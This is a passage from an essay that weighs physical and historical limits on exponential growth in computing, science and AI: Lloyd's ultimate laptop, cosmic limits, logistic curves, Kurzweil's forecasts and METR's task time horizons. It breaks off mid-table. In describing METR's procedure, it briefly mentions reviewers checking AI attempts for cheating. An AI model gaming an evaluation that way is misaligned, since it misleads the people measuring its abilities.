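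Lloyd applied these results to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Assuming that all the matter had turned into radiation, he estimated the memory at about 2 × 10³¹ bits, well below Bekenstein's bound. Compressing the laptop into a black hole would leave its speed the same but cut its memory to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, or five petabytes, and the black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

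These figures assume complete control over matter at nearly 600 million kelvin. Lloyd compares the laptop's memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The machine could make at most one error per 10¹⁰ operations without overheating. Even at that rate, it would have to take in energy and shed heat at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

Lloyd therefore also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It has about 10²⁵ nuclei, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, or 10⁴⁰ operations per second in total. This target is more plausible because small quantum computers already store one bit per nucleus and flip it as fast as the theorem allows. But they have only a few bits, and almost all of their energy remains in the form of mass.

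Other physicists have argued for tighter limits. According to *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, gravity lowers the laptop's maximum speed by a factor of 1,000 if its parts work in parallel and by a factor of a billion if they work in sequence. Such corrections make little difference to exponential growth, which would reach a limit 1,000 times lower only about ten doublings sooner.

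### The speed of light

A civilisation that has reached the limit for one kilogram can use more kilograms, but it has to travel to collect them. If its machines spread outward in all directions at the speed of light, then after t years they have reached a volume of

V = (4/3)πc³t³.

The reachable volume grows without end, but its yearly growth rate falls as 3/t, where t is the number of years of expansion. The rate is 3% after a century and 0.3% after 1,000 years. Any exponential, however slow, eventually overtakes this volume. Computing can then keep doubling only if each kilogram of matter computes faster, and the Margolus–Levitin limit caps that speed.

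Ord argues that physical limits also apply to the growth of intelligence. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and growth beyond it would be "slow and cubic". If a mind that used the whole galaxy would be more intelligent than one that used a single star, it would take a very long time to come into existence.

The speed of light also limits how quickly the parts of a large computer can communicate. A signal takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross Lloyd's laptop, and in that time each of its bits could flip billions of times. In a computer as wide as the orbit of Neptune, a signal would take about eight hours to cross. Such a machine could do an enormous amount of work on problems that split into independent parts, but it would be slow at problems in which each step depends on a result from a distant part of the machine.

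### The computing capacity of the universe

In 2002 Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, extended the calculation to everything inside the cosmic horizon, the region from which light has had time to reach us. The energy in that region sets the number of operations per second, and multiplying by the age of the universe t gives a simple total:

operations ≈ (t / t_P)²,

where t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. The result is about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, on about 10⁹⁰ bits, or on 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can store information too. Lloyd assumed the standard Big Bang model with matter close to the density at which the universe just barely expands forever, and he ignored factors smaller than about ten. He estimated generously that all the computers people had ever built had performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

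That total covers only past computation. Krauss and Starkman showed in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) that future computation is also finite, even in a universe that lasts forever, if the expansion keeps accelerating as it does now. In such a universe, galaxies farther away than c/H, where H is the rate of expansion, recede faster than light and are out of reach forever.

Krauss and Starkman imagined a civilisation that sends out self-copying machines at almost the speed of light. The machines turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Only radiation from within half the distance to the horizon can ever get back, and that region is one-eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion of the universe also stretches the radiation on its way, leaving it with one-eighth of its energy on average. The civilisation therefore collects 1/64 of the energy within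 the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

The horizon emits faint radiation at a temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and keeping a computer colder than that would take a constant supply of energy. At this temperature, processing each bit takes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy (Landauer's limit), so the available energy is enough to process at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits in the whole future of the universe. Machines that computed on site and sent back only their results could process about a sixth as many.

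Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law cannot last more than 600 years for any civilisation. They do not show how they converted bits into years, but their limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits is about 399 doublings of a single bit, which would take 599 years at 18 months each. Starting from Lloyd's estimate for all past computing leaves only about 295 doublings, or 440 years. The 600-year figure is therefore a generous upper bound, but it assumes that cosmic acceleration stays constant and that the computer must use energy to process each bit.

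### Running out of atoms

The physicist Melvin Vopson calculated a limit for data, using the atoms of the Earth. Vopson (2020), in *The information catastrophe*, began with an estimate by IBM that the world produces 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes a day, or 7.3 × 10²¹ bits a year. If production grows by a fraction f each year, the total after n years is

N(n) = (7.3 × 10²¹ / f) · [(1 + f)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1].

The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms. If the amount of information grows by 20% a year, bits will outnumber those atoms after about 340 years. This would take about 150 years at 50% growth, 1,200 at 5% and 6,000 at 1%.

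The growth rate affects the projected date far more than the starting point does. IDC's figure for 2025, about 218 zettabytes, is some 240 times the annual number of bits Vopson started from, yet using it would bring the date for 20% annual growth forward by only 30 years. A more serious weakness is that the formula counts every bit ever produced as if none were deleted, although most data disappears quickly. Vopson chose the 1% growth rate partly to allow for deletion, and noted that growth might level off if fewer new people came online.

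Energy would run short before atoms did. At Landauer's minimum energy for writing a bit, which several experiments support, the data production Vopson began with would need less than a millionth of a watt. Even at that minimum, production growing by 20% a year would need 18.5 trillion watts, all the power humanity now uses, after about 250 years. That figure comes from Vopson's preprint. The journal version gives about 285 years in one place and 300 in another because it misprints human power use as a thousand times too large.

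Vopson also calculated that data would make up half of the Earth's mass after about 500 years at 20% growth. The calculation relies on his hypothesis that a stored bit has mass, which he says no experiment has confirmed.

The same arithmetic applies to slower growth. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, an American grant-maker who writes about the long-term future, assumes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year, his estimate for the richest countries. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, even on a high estimate of its mass, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Energy use would reach a limit sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year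 would match the output of the Sun within 1,400 years and the output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500.

Many readers objected that economic value, unlike energy or stored bits, can grow without using more matter, because people might come to enjoy things they value more. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky replied by asking how good those things would have to be. He supposed that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as the world economy produces in a year, and imagined a year of such seconds. Even if every atom in the galaxy were a person having that year, 2% growth would reach their combined value within 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those lives to become 20 billion times better.

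Karnofsky says that this does not prove such growth impossible. It mainly raises the question of why anyone should expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last another 10,000 years. That question is worth asking about the second premise, which often has little support besides the trend.

### From today's chips to the ceiling

How long computing would take to reach one of these ceilings depends partly on its current capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. According to *Deterministic Retrieval at Scale* (2026), an H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second,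 so 40 million could perform up to about 4 × 10²² per second.

The one-kilogram laptop could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. The ratio is about 1.35 × 10²⁸, so the number of doublings is

log₂(1.35 × 10²⁸) ≈ 93.

If their computing power doubled every two years, the world's AI chips would match that kilogram in 187 years, around 2213. If it doubled every six months, they would match it in 47 years, around 2073.

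The table below shows the same calculation for other ceilings. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts humanity's present energy use at about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the output of the Sun at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Multiplying these by 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule gives the two rows for Landauer's limit. The last row is 10¹²⁰ operations divided by the age of the universe.

| Ceiling | Operations per second | Doublings from today | Years at two years each | Years at six months each |
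|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present energy use, at Landauer's limit | 7 × 10³³ | 37 | 75 | 19 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 58 | 116 | 29 |
| The Sun's output, at Landauer's limit | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 81 | 163 | 41 |
| The ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 93 | 187 | 47 |
| All matter in the observable universe | 3 × 10¹⁰² | 265 | 531 | 133 |

These figures are rough. A 16-bit arithmetic operation takes many elementary steps, and if it takes 1,000, each row loses ten doublings. But *Photons = Tokens* reports that clusters of AI chips reach only about half their peak speed, which adds one doubling.

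The last row is also impossible to reach on schedule. With a doubling every six months, growth would require all the matter in the observable universe after 133 years. By then, machines travelling at the speed of light would have gone only 133 light-years, a small fraction of the way across our galaxy. The speed of light would therefore have ended the exponential growth long before that point.

Lloyd made a similar estimate in 2000. A computer of the time performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second, forty orders of magnitude fewer than the ultimate laptop, and he estimated that Moore's law would close the gap in 250 years. He thought it highly unlikely that the law would last that long.

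### Tipler's Omega Point

Frank Tipler, an American mathematical physicist, proposed a way to perform infinitely many operations before the end of time. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he considered a universe that stops expanding and collapses. The time before the final collapse would be finite, but a computer could fit infinitely many steps into it by speeding up. If the first step takes half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, infinitely many steps take one second in total.

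The Margolus–Levitin theorem shows what this requires. The greatest number of operations between now and the end, at time t*, is

(2/πħ) ∫ E(t) dt.

The total amount of computation can become infinite by a finite time t* only if the available energy E does too, and growth in proportion to 1/(t* − t) is just fast enough. Tipler thought that the collapse of the universe could supply the energy. Life would spread through the whole universe and then steer the collapse so that space shrank faster in some directions than in others. Machines could draw more and more energy from the resulting temperature differences as the end approached. To the minds running on those machines, time would seem to go on forever.

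Tipler called the final state the Omega Point, a name he took from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and identified it with God. He expected it to know everything that can be known and to resurrect the dead as perfect simulations. His version of the argument comes closest to literal omniscience and omnipotence, and it does the most to explain where infinite computation would come from.

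But the proposal needs a universe that collapses. In 1998 two teams of astronomers measuring the distances of exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy that drives the acceleration. If so, the expansion will never reverse, and the energy within reach will shrink with time instead of growing without limit.

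In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman found that life's future is especially bleak in this kind of universe. The one exception they saw was that a computer that lost almost no energy as heat could, under certain assumptions, perform infinitely many computations with a finite supply of energy. They doubted that a conscious mind could work this way, because it has to observe its surroundings and, if its memory is finite, erase old memories to make room for new ones.

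Tipler later argued that future life could stop the acceleration of the universe's expansion by destroying ordinary matter on a vast scale. His theory therefore depends on speculative particle physics as well as on engineering a whole universe. A collapse would also be possible if the energy of empty space faded and became negative. But the last stages of any collapse would reach densities for which physicists have no accepted theory of gravity, so nobody knows whether machines could work there.

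### How much room the ceilings leave

Defenders of the moderate reading, including Kurzweil, can accept all of these limits, because a ceiling 93 doublings away does not contradict a forecast about 2045. Sharma shows how far computation could grow even without better chips. Data centres used only about 0.24% of the world's energy in 2024. At 10¹² operations per joule, a realistic efficiency for today's AI hardware, all the energy that humanity now uses would support 2 × 10²⁵ operations per second, about 500 times the present capacity of the world's AI chips. The solar energy that reaches the Earth would support about 250,000 times the present capacity. The Sun's entire output would support 3.8 × 10³⁸ operations per second, about 10¹⁶ times the present capacity, though Sharma treats anything beyond the energy that reaches the Earth as a thought experiment.

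The limits do not imply that growth will slow down soon, and Karnofsky thinks it may well speed up before it ends. By his estimate, the world economy could double every year for about 250 years, or every month for about 20 years, before it ran into limits like the one set by the number of atoms in the galaxy. On this view, the limits show that the present growth rate is temporary, but not whether stagnation, collapse or explosive growth will come next.

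This reply refutes the argument that the laws of physics must make AI level off in the next few decades, but only by dropping the claim that growth can continue forever. It also gives no reason to think that growth will come close to the physical limits. Ord notes that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI, uses an estimate by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu that current types of chip could reach about 5 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of five. The best chip on Sharma's list has a peak rating of 4 × 10¹³, which leaves room for about seven more doublings in energy efficiency.

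## Why exponential curves bend, and why the bend is hard to date

The physical ceilings on computing are dozens of doublings away, but most things that grow exponentially slow down long before they reach a limit set by physics. Rabbits in a new country multiply until they run short of food and space. The usual model for this kind of slowing is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed in the nineteenth century for populations in a confined area:

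dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K).

A is the size of whatever is growing, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, k is the growth rate it would have without a ceiling, and K is the ceiling. A/K is the share of the ceiling already used, so the bracket is the share left. While A is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. When A reaches half of K, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half of k. This is the inflection point, where the amount added each year is largest. Growth then slows toward zero as A approaches K.

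K stands for a resource in the case of the rabbits and for demand in the case of a new product, whose makers sell mostly replacements once nearly every household owns one. Growth can also slow because each further step takes more effort than the last, or because of crowding, as when scientists publish more papers than their colleagues can read.

Growth may also be limited by something that nobody plotted. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008), a philosopher of science, gives the example of devices that send signals from the brain to a computer. Users managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts expected the devices to match the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that sending each bit took great concentration. Faster electronics would not remove that limit, because engineers would first have to know much more about how particular thoughts correspond to brain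 processes.

Some growth ends more abruptly than the logistic equation allows. In *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off two more. The doubling stops when the fuel runs out or the explosion blows it apart. Bess describes the doubling as continuing for many hundreds of cycles, but a kilogram of uranium contains only enough atoms for about 81.

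### Price's forecast for science

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science at Yale, applied the logistic curve to the growth of science in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He counted journals, articles and scientists back to the seventeenth century and found that each had doubled every 10 to 15 years. The foreword to the 1986 edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, puts the total growth at a factor of 100,000 in three centuries.

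Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, also explained why science grows this way. An average paper receives about one citation a year, and it takes about twelve citations to make a new paper. The stock of papers therefore grows by about 8% a year and doubles in nine years.

Price thought this could not last. In a passage from his 1963 book, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*, he wrote that two more orders of magnitude would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population", and concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. The arithmetic is right, since a hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, or 66 to 100 years at his rates. He also wondered whether the previous 250 years had been an "adolescent stage" of science (quoted in Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*) and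 whether science was about to reach its adult size.

Money would run out before people did. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books explained in June 1963 that Price had found the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the total number of scientists, while the cost of research grows as the square of the total. Tripling the number of good scientists would therefore take nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money. Research already took about 2% of America's national product, so 81 times as much would have exceeded the whole economy.

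By 1965 Price believed the bend had begun. He wrote that since about 1950 the growth of science in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen further and further behind the old trend. He also argued that the change from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times, whatever the ceiling. This is about right for a logistic curve, which takes 3.2 of its original doubling times to climb from a tenth of its ceiling to half, however high the ceiling is. Three doubling times are 30 to 45 years, so Price expected a "virtual breakdown" of growth in these countries between about 1980 and 1995. For the world as a whole he expected the usual doubling to continue, because developing countries would make up the difference.

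### What happened to the growth of science

The world's output of scientific papers has kept doubling at close to the old rate. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combined four databases of publications, one going back to 1665. The total number of papers ever published grew by 3.78% a year between 1881 and 1952, and then by 5.08% a year up to 2018, doubling every 14 years. World growth sped up at about the time Price saw the leading countries begin to slow.

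Bornmann and colleagues also tested Price's logistic curve against an exponential over the whole period. The exponential fitted better for all publications together, though the logistic curve fitted slightly better in the physical and technical sciences. Several exponentials joined end to end, each with its own growth rate, fitted far better than either. The test's use of running totals is a weakness, because they include every paper since the beginning and so respond slowly when yearly output slows.

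*Discovery* (2026), a report from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, counts 2.19 million scientific articles worldwide in 2014 and 3.53 million in 2024, which implies a doubling time of 14.6 years. But the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan together published only 1.6% more in 2024 than in 2014, while output nearly tripled in both China and India, which together account for 65% of the world's increase.

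This is the pattern Price described in 1965, with rich countries levelling off and others keeping up the world total, but it arrived much later than he expected. Bornmann and colleagues found that after 1983, in the period for which he had forecast a breakdown, Britain's total was still growing by 6.42% a year. The recent counts may also overstate world growth. NCSES warns that they include fraudulent articles from "paper mills", whose output reportedly doubles every year and a half, and articles generated by AI.

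The scientific workforce has grown more slowly than in Price's data. Global Issues' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (2021) reports that the number of scientists rose 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, a rate at which it would double in about 22 years. The number of papers published each year rose 15% over the same period, so most of that growth probably came from more scientists rather than more papers per scientist.

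Scientists are still far from outnumbering everyone else. According to Medipol University's *Goal 9 • Industry, Innovation and Infrastructure*, the world had 1,143 researchers per million people in 2015 and 1,352 in 2021, or about one for every 740 people. At that rate of growth, it would take about 260 years to reach two per person. Research spending also remains a small share of the economy. The United States spent 3.4% of its national output on research in 2024, less than double the share it spent in Price's day.

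### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Theodore Modis, whose logistic fit to historical milestones put the peak rate of change in the past, makes a similar argument against the singularity. He thinks its advocates have mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential and extended it far beyond the point where it will bend. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, so if his fit is right, the total change still to come will be no greater than the change that has already happened.

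Lists of milestones are limited evidence for such a large conclusion. Historians need time to agree on which recent events mattered, so a list may include fewer recent ones even if change has not slowed. His preference for the logistic curve over an exponential also depends on small differences between curves that look alike over most of their length.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then flattening out. In the 2001 essay, he writes that Moore's law is itself an S-curve and would end by 2019 at the latest, because the parts of a transistor would then be only a few atoms wide. His claim of continued exponential growth is about computing as a whole. He argues that as one technology flattens out, a different one takes over and begins its own S-curve, so the line along the top of all the curves (the envelope) keeps rising exponentially.

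Kurzweil's main example is the series of five technologies behind his graph of computing per dollar. The 1890 American census used electromechanical calculators. Machines built from telephone relays helped to break German codes in the Second World War, and a vacuum-tube computer predicted Eisenhower's election in 1952. Transistors followed, then integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he describes how engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller. The transistor then succeeded because it worked in a completely different way.

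Kurzweil also answers the comparison with rabbits. A population of rabbits lives on a fixed stock of food, but he argues that technology draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources. One is the growing power of its own tools. The other is the variety of the world around it, since human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new problems and ideas.

Price had considered the same possibility. According to The New York Review of Books, he noted that growth may level off at its ceiling or swing wildly up and down, as mineral production has done. Conditions may also change so much that a new curve starts from the old ceiling. Price called this "escalation", and his example was the founding of universities at the end of the Middle Ages. He and Kurzweil agreed that a new curve could follow the old one, but disagreed about whether anyone could count on it.

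A chain of S-curves produces an exponential only under certain conditions. Suppose each new technology multiplies computing per dollar by a factor F before it flattens, and that a new one takes over every D years. The average doubling time is then

D / log₂F.

If each technology brings a hundredfold improvement, or 6.6 doublings, a new one has to arrive every 13 years to keep the doubling time at two years. If the next one arrives after 26 years, the average doubling time for that stage is four years. It is also four years if the next one arrives on schedule but brings only a tenfold improvement. Kurzweil's two resources are reasons to expect more inventions, but they do not determine how large the improvements will be or when they will arrive.

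The main evidence left is the record, in which all four handovers succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for turning such a record into odds, gives the next handover a 5 in 6 chance if nothing else is known. But reaching the limit for a one-kilogram computer, 93 doublings away, would take 14 successive hundredfold improvements, which the same rule gives about a one in four chance. Even this may be too high, because Kurzweil chose computing as his example after it had had a long run of success. Nordmann points out that he saw people walk on the Moon "with little to come of it".

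Nordmann also notes that in 2008 the chip industry was worrying about whether nanotechnology could keep Moore's law going, while singularity writers assumed it would. He adds that Moore's law had held partly because the industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums on meeting it. This partly supports Kurzweil's argument, since companies that profit from growth will pay to find the next technology. But their spending won't help if no such technology exists, and they may stop paying if each improvement becomes too expensive.

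In 2001 Kurzweil expected the sixth technology to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, with optical, DNA and quantum computing as other candidates. None of these has replaced the silicon chip as the basis of general computing. The latest points on an updated version of his graph are all Nvidia graphics processors, which are still integrated circuits, the fifth technology. Integrated circuits have therefore lasted longer than he predicted, which has kept the trend going but delayed the next test of his theory.

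### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

If growth does follow a logistic curve, it might seem that a careful observer could see the bend coming. The mathematics shows why this is so difficult. Let E be the exponential that the curve would have followed if there had been no ceiling. Solving the logistic equation gives

A = E(1 − A/K).

The curve therefore falls short of the exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% too low, and at 10% it is 10% too low. By then, a quantity that had been doubling every two years is less than four months behind the exponential, even though only about 3.3 doublings (log₂10) remain before growth stops.

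The table follows two logistic curves that start out alike, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Logistic curve, ceiling 100 | Logistic curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.8 | 15.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.2 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 | 113 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 |

After three doublings, the two curves are only 7% apart, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. They differ by a factor of two only after seven doublings, when the lower curve has already passed its inflection point and cannot double again.

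Real forecasters have a harder task, because they do not know the original growth rate and have to estimate it from the same data. Suppose a quantity starts with a doubling time of 24 months, and someone measures it while it climbs from 1% to 10% of its ceiling. An ordinary exponential with a doubling time of 25 months passes through both ends of that record and never differs from the true curve by more than 3% in between. Measurement errors of a few per cent would hide the bend. The errors in the history of computing are far larger. Gray and Kurzweil disagree by more than a factor of two about how fast the early machines improved. Analysts who fit S-curves to AI time horizons face the same difficulty.

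A forecaster can do better by estimating the ceiling from something other than the curve, such as the number of households that might buy a product. Price did this when he compared the number of scientists with the population. But this gives only an upper limit. Growth may stop far below it for some other reason, and when several limits are possible, the forecaster has to know which will take effect first.

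*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, lists five things that could slow AI down: computing power, algorithms, training data, the pace of real-world experiments and the unpredictability of the world. Any one of them is enough to end exponential growth. The essay concludes that AI will level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything that humans know.

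A commenter on the essay agreed that progress would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, much more slowly than computer circuits switch, and a human brain has to be small enough to fit through the birth canal. The two writers disagree about K, the level at which the curve flattens, which can't be determined from the early part of the curve. The bend that the essay predicted "quite soon" has not yet appeared in AI computing or in time horizons. By NCSES's count, the yearly output of scientific papers grew by 40% between 2018 and 2024, although the essay says that the number of papers is starting to flatten out.

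Exponential growth can't continue forever in a finite world. But this is true whether a curve has one doubling left or ninety, so it can't be used to predict when the growth will end.

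## How well extrapolated trends have forecast

Nobody can tell from early data where an S-curve will flatten, so people who expect growth to continue are mostly relying on the trend itself. Earlier forecasts of this kind offer one way to judge whether that is reasonable, and researchers have tested thousands of them, looking up to about twenty years ahead.

### Tests on past data

Researchers can test a forecasting rule by hindcasting, which means using data up to some past year to forecast the years that followed, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and two colleagues did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) for 62 technologies, ranging from chemicals and beer to solar panels and memory chips.

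The study compared six rules for forecasting the cost of a technology. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The results were close because production tended to grow exponentially, and when it does, both rules predict almost the same costs. If production levelled off, the fall in cost would slow down under Wright's law but continue at the same rate under Moore's law.

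Farmer and François Lafond worked out how far such forecasts can be trusted in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the average yearly change (negative when costs fall), and n(t) is a random shock whose typical size is K. Nothing in the model pulls the cost back to its old trend line after a bad year, so a forecaster should start from the latest cost and not from the line. If the forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the typical error in y is

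K · √(τ + τ²/m).

Under the square root, the τ term accounts for future shocks and the τ²/m term for error in the estimated average rate. The second term is larger when the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

Suppose a cost falls by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%, and the forecaster has 20 years of data. The true cost five years ahead has a 95% chance of being within a factor of about 2 of the forecast. That factor grows to about 6 at twenty years, 50 at fifty and 1,300 at a hundred.

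Farmer and Lafond checked the model against thousands of hindcasts, most of which used only five yearly changes to predict up to twenty years ahead. The errors were spread roughly as the model predicted, once it allowed for some correlation between one year's shock and the next. This is good evidence that extrapolation works over such periods. But the sample favours technologies that succeeded, because Farmer and Lafond set aside 13 of their original 66 technologies that showed no clear improvement, and people seldom keep long records of products that failed early.

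### Solar power and processor speed

Forecasters can also go wrong by expecting growth to slow too soon. For well over a decade, the main scenarios in the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* showed the world adding solar panels at about the rate at the time, or only slightly faster, while the amount actually added each year kept climbing. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made these misses famous with a chart on which each new edition's nearly flat line starts higher than the last. The 2009 edition expected 244 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030, but the world passed that level in 2016.

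The agency replies that its scenarios are not forecasts, because they show what would happen under particular government policies. That is fair, but many readers used them as forecasts, and the errors were in the same direction year after year. Assuming steady exponential growth would have given more accurate results for much of the period. Solar capacity rose from about 23 gigawatts at the end of 2009 to about 300 at the end of 2016, doubling roughly every 1.9 years. At that rate it would have reached about 5,600 gigawatts by the end of 2024, but the actual figure was around 2,000.

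Processor speed, by contrast, stopped following its trend. Intel's 8086 chip of 1978 ran at 5 megahertz, or 5 million cycles per second, and its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz. Speed had doubled every 2.7 years for 26 years, a long and steady record. Extending that trend by another 20 years gives more than 500 gigahertz in 2024, but the fastest desktop processors that year reached about 6. The chip industry's 2001 roadmap projected that processors would pass 10 gigahertz by 2010.

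Heat ended the rapid growth in clock speed. Engineers had been lowering the voltage each time they shrank a transistor, which kept the heat from a given area of chip roughly constant even as it ran faster. In the early 2000s they could no longer lower the voltage much without transistors leaking current, so extra speed meant extra heat. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, and the number of transistors per chip kept growing. In 2004 the trends in transistor count and clock speed looked equally sound, but forecasts that extended the transistor trend would have stayed nearly right for years after those that extended the clock-speed trend were badly wrong. Improvement in memory chips slowed in stages after 1998.

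### Kurzweil's dated predictions

Kurzweil made an unusually large number of predictions with dates, so people can check his accuracy. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2010, he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, for a score of 86%.

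In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to judge the same batch of predictions. They rated a little over 40% as true or weakly true, and about as many as false or weakly false. In 2020 he did the same with the predictions for 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half to be plainly false. Volunteers can be too strict, and many of the predictions were vague enough to allow honest disagreement. Even so, a gap of more than 40 percentage points is a good reason not to rely on forecasters' ratings of their own predictions.

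Most of these predictions went beyond any trend line. For example, Kurzweil expected people in 2009 to create most text by speaking to a computer, which depended on their habits as well as on the speed of chips. He did better when he extended a measured curve over a short period. In 1990 he used the steady rise in chess programs' ratings to predict that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same method was less accurate over a longer period. His prediction that computing per dollar would double every year, extended from 2005 to his 2024 book, was off by only a quarter in the number of doublings but by a factor of 23 in the amount of computing.

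### METR's time horizon

An important test of extrapolation in AI is still under way. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

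METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The AI model then tries each task about six times. An automatic test scores each attempt, and reviewers look for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

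log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t,

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. A stronger model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and each further rise of 0.6 in α doubles it.

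The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and models usually finish much faster than people do. Results also vary among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that an exponential fitted the record much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. They predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

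Horizons have since grown faster than that forecast. The best model of early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Three doublings over the next 21 months would have raised that to about eight hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, instead reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

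Some of the change in pace comes from the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new set, compared with 165 on the old one. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others.

The January figures allow a cleaner test, because METR published them before the outcome. The table takes the 293-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and extends it by one year at each growth rate METR reported.

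| Period used to estimate the rate | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
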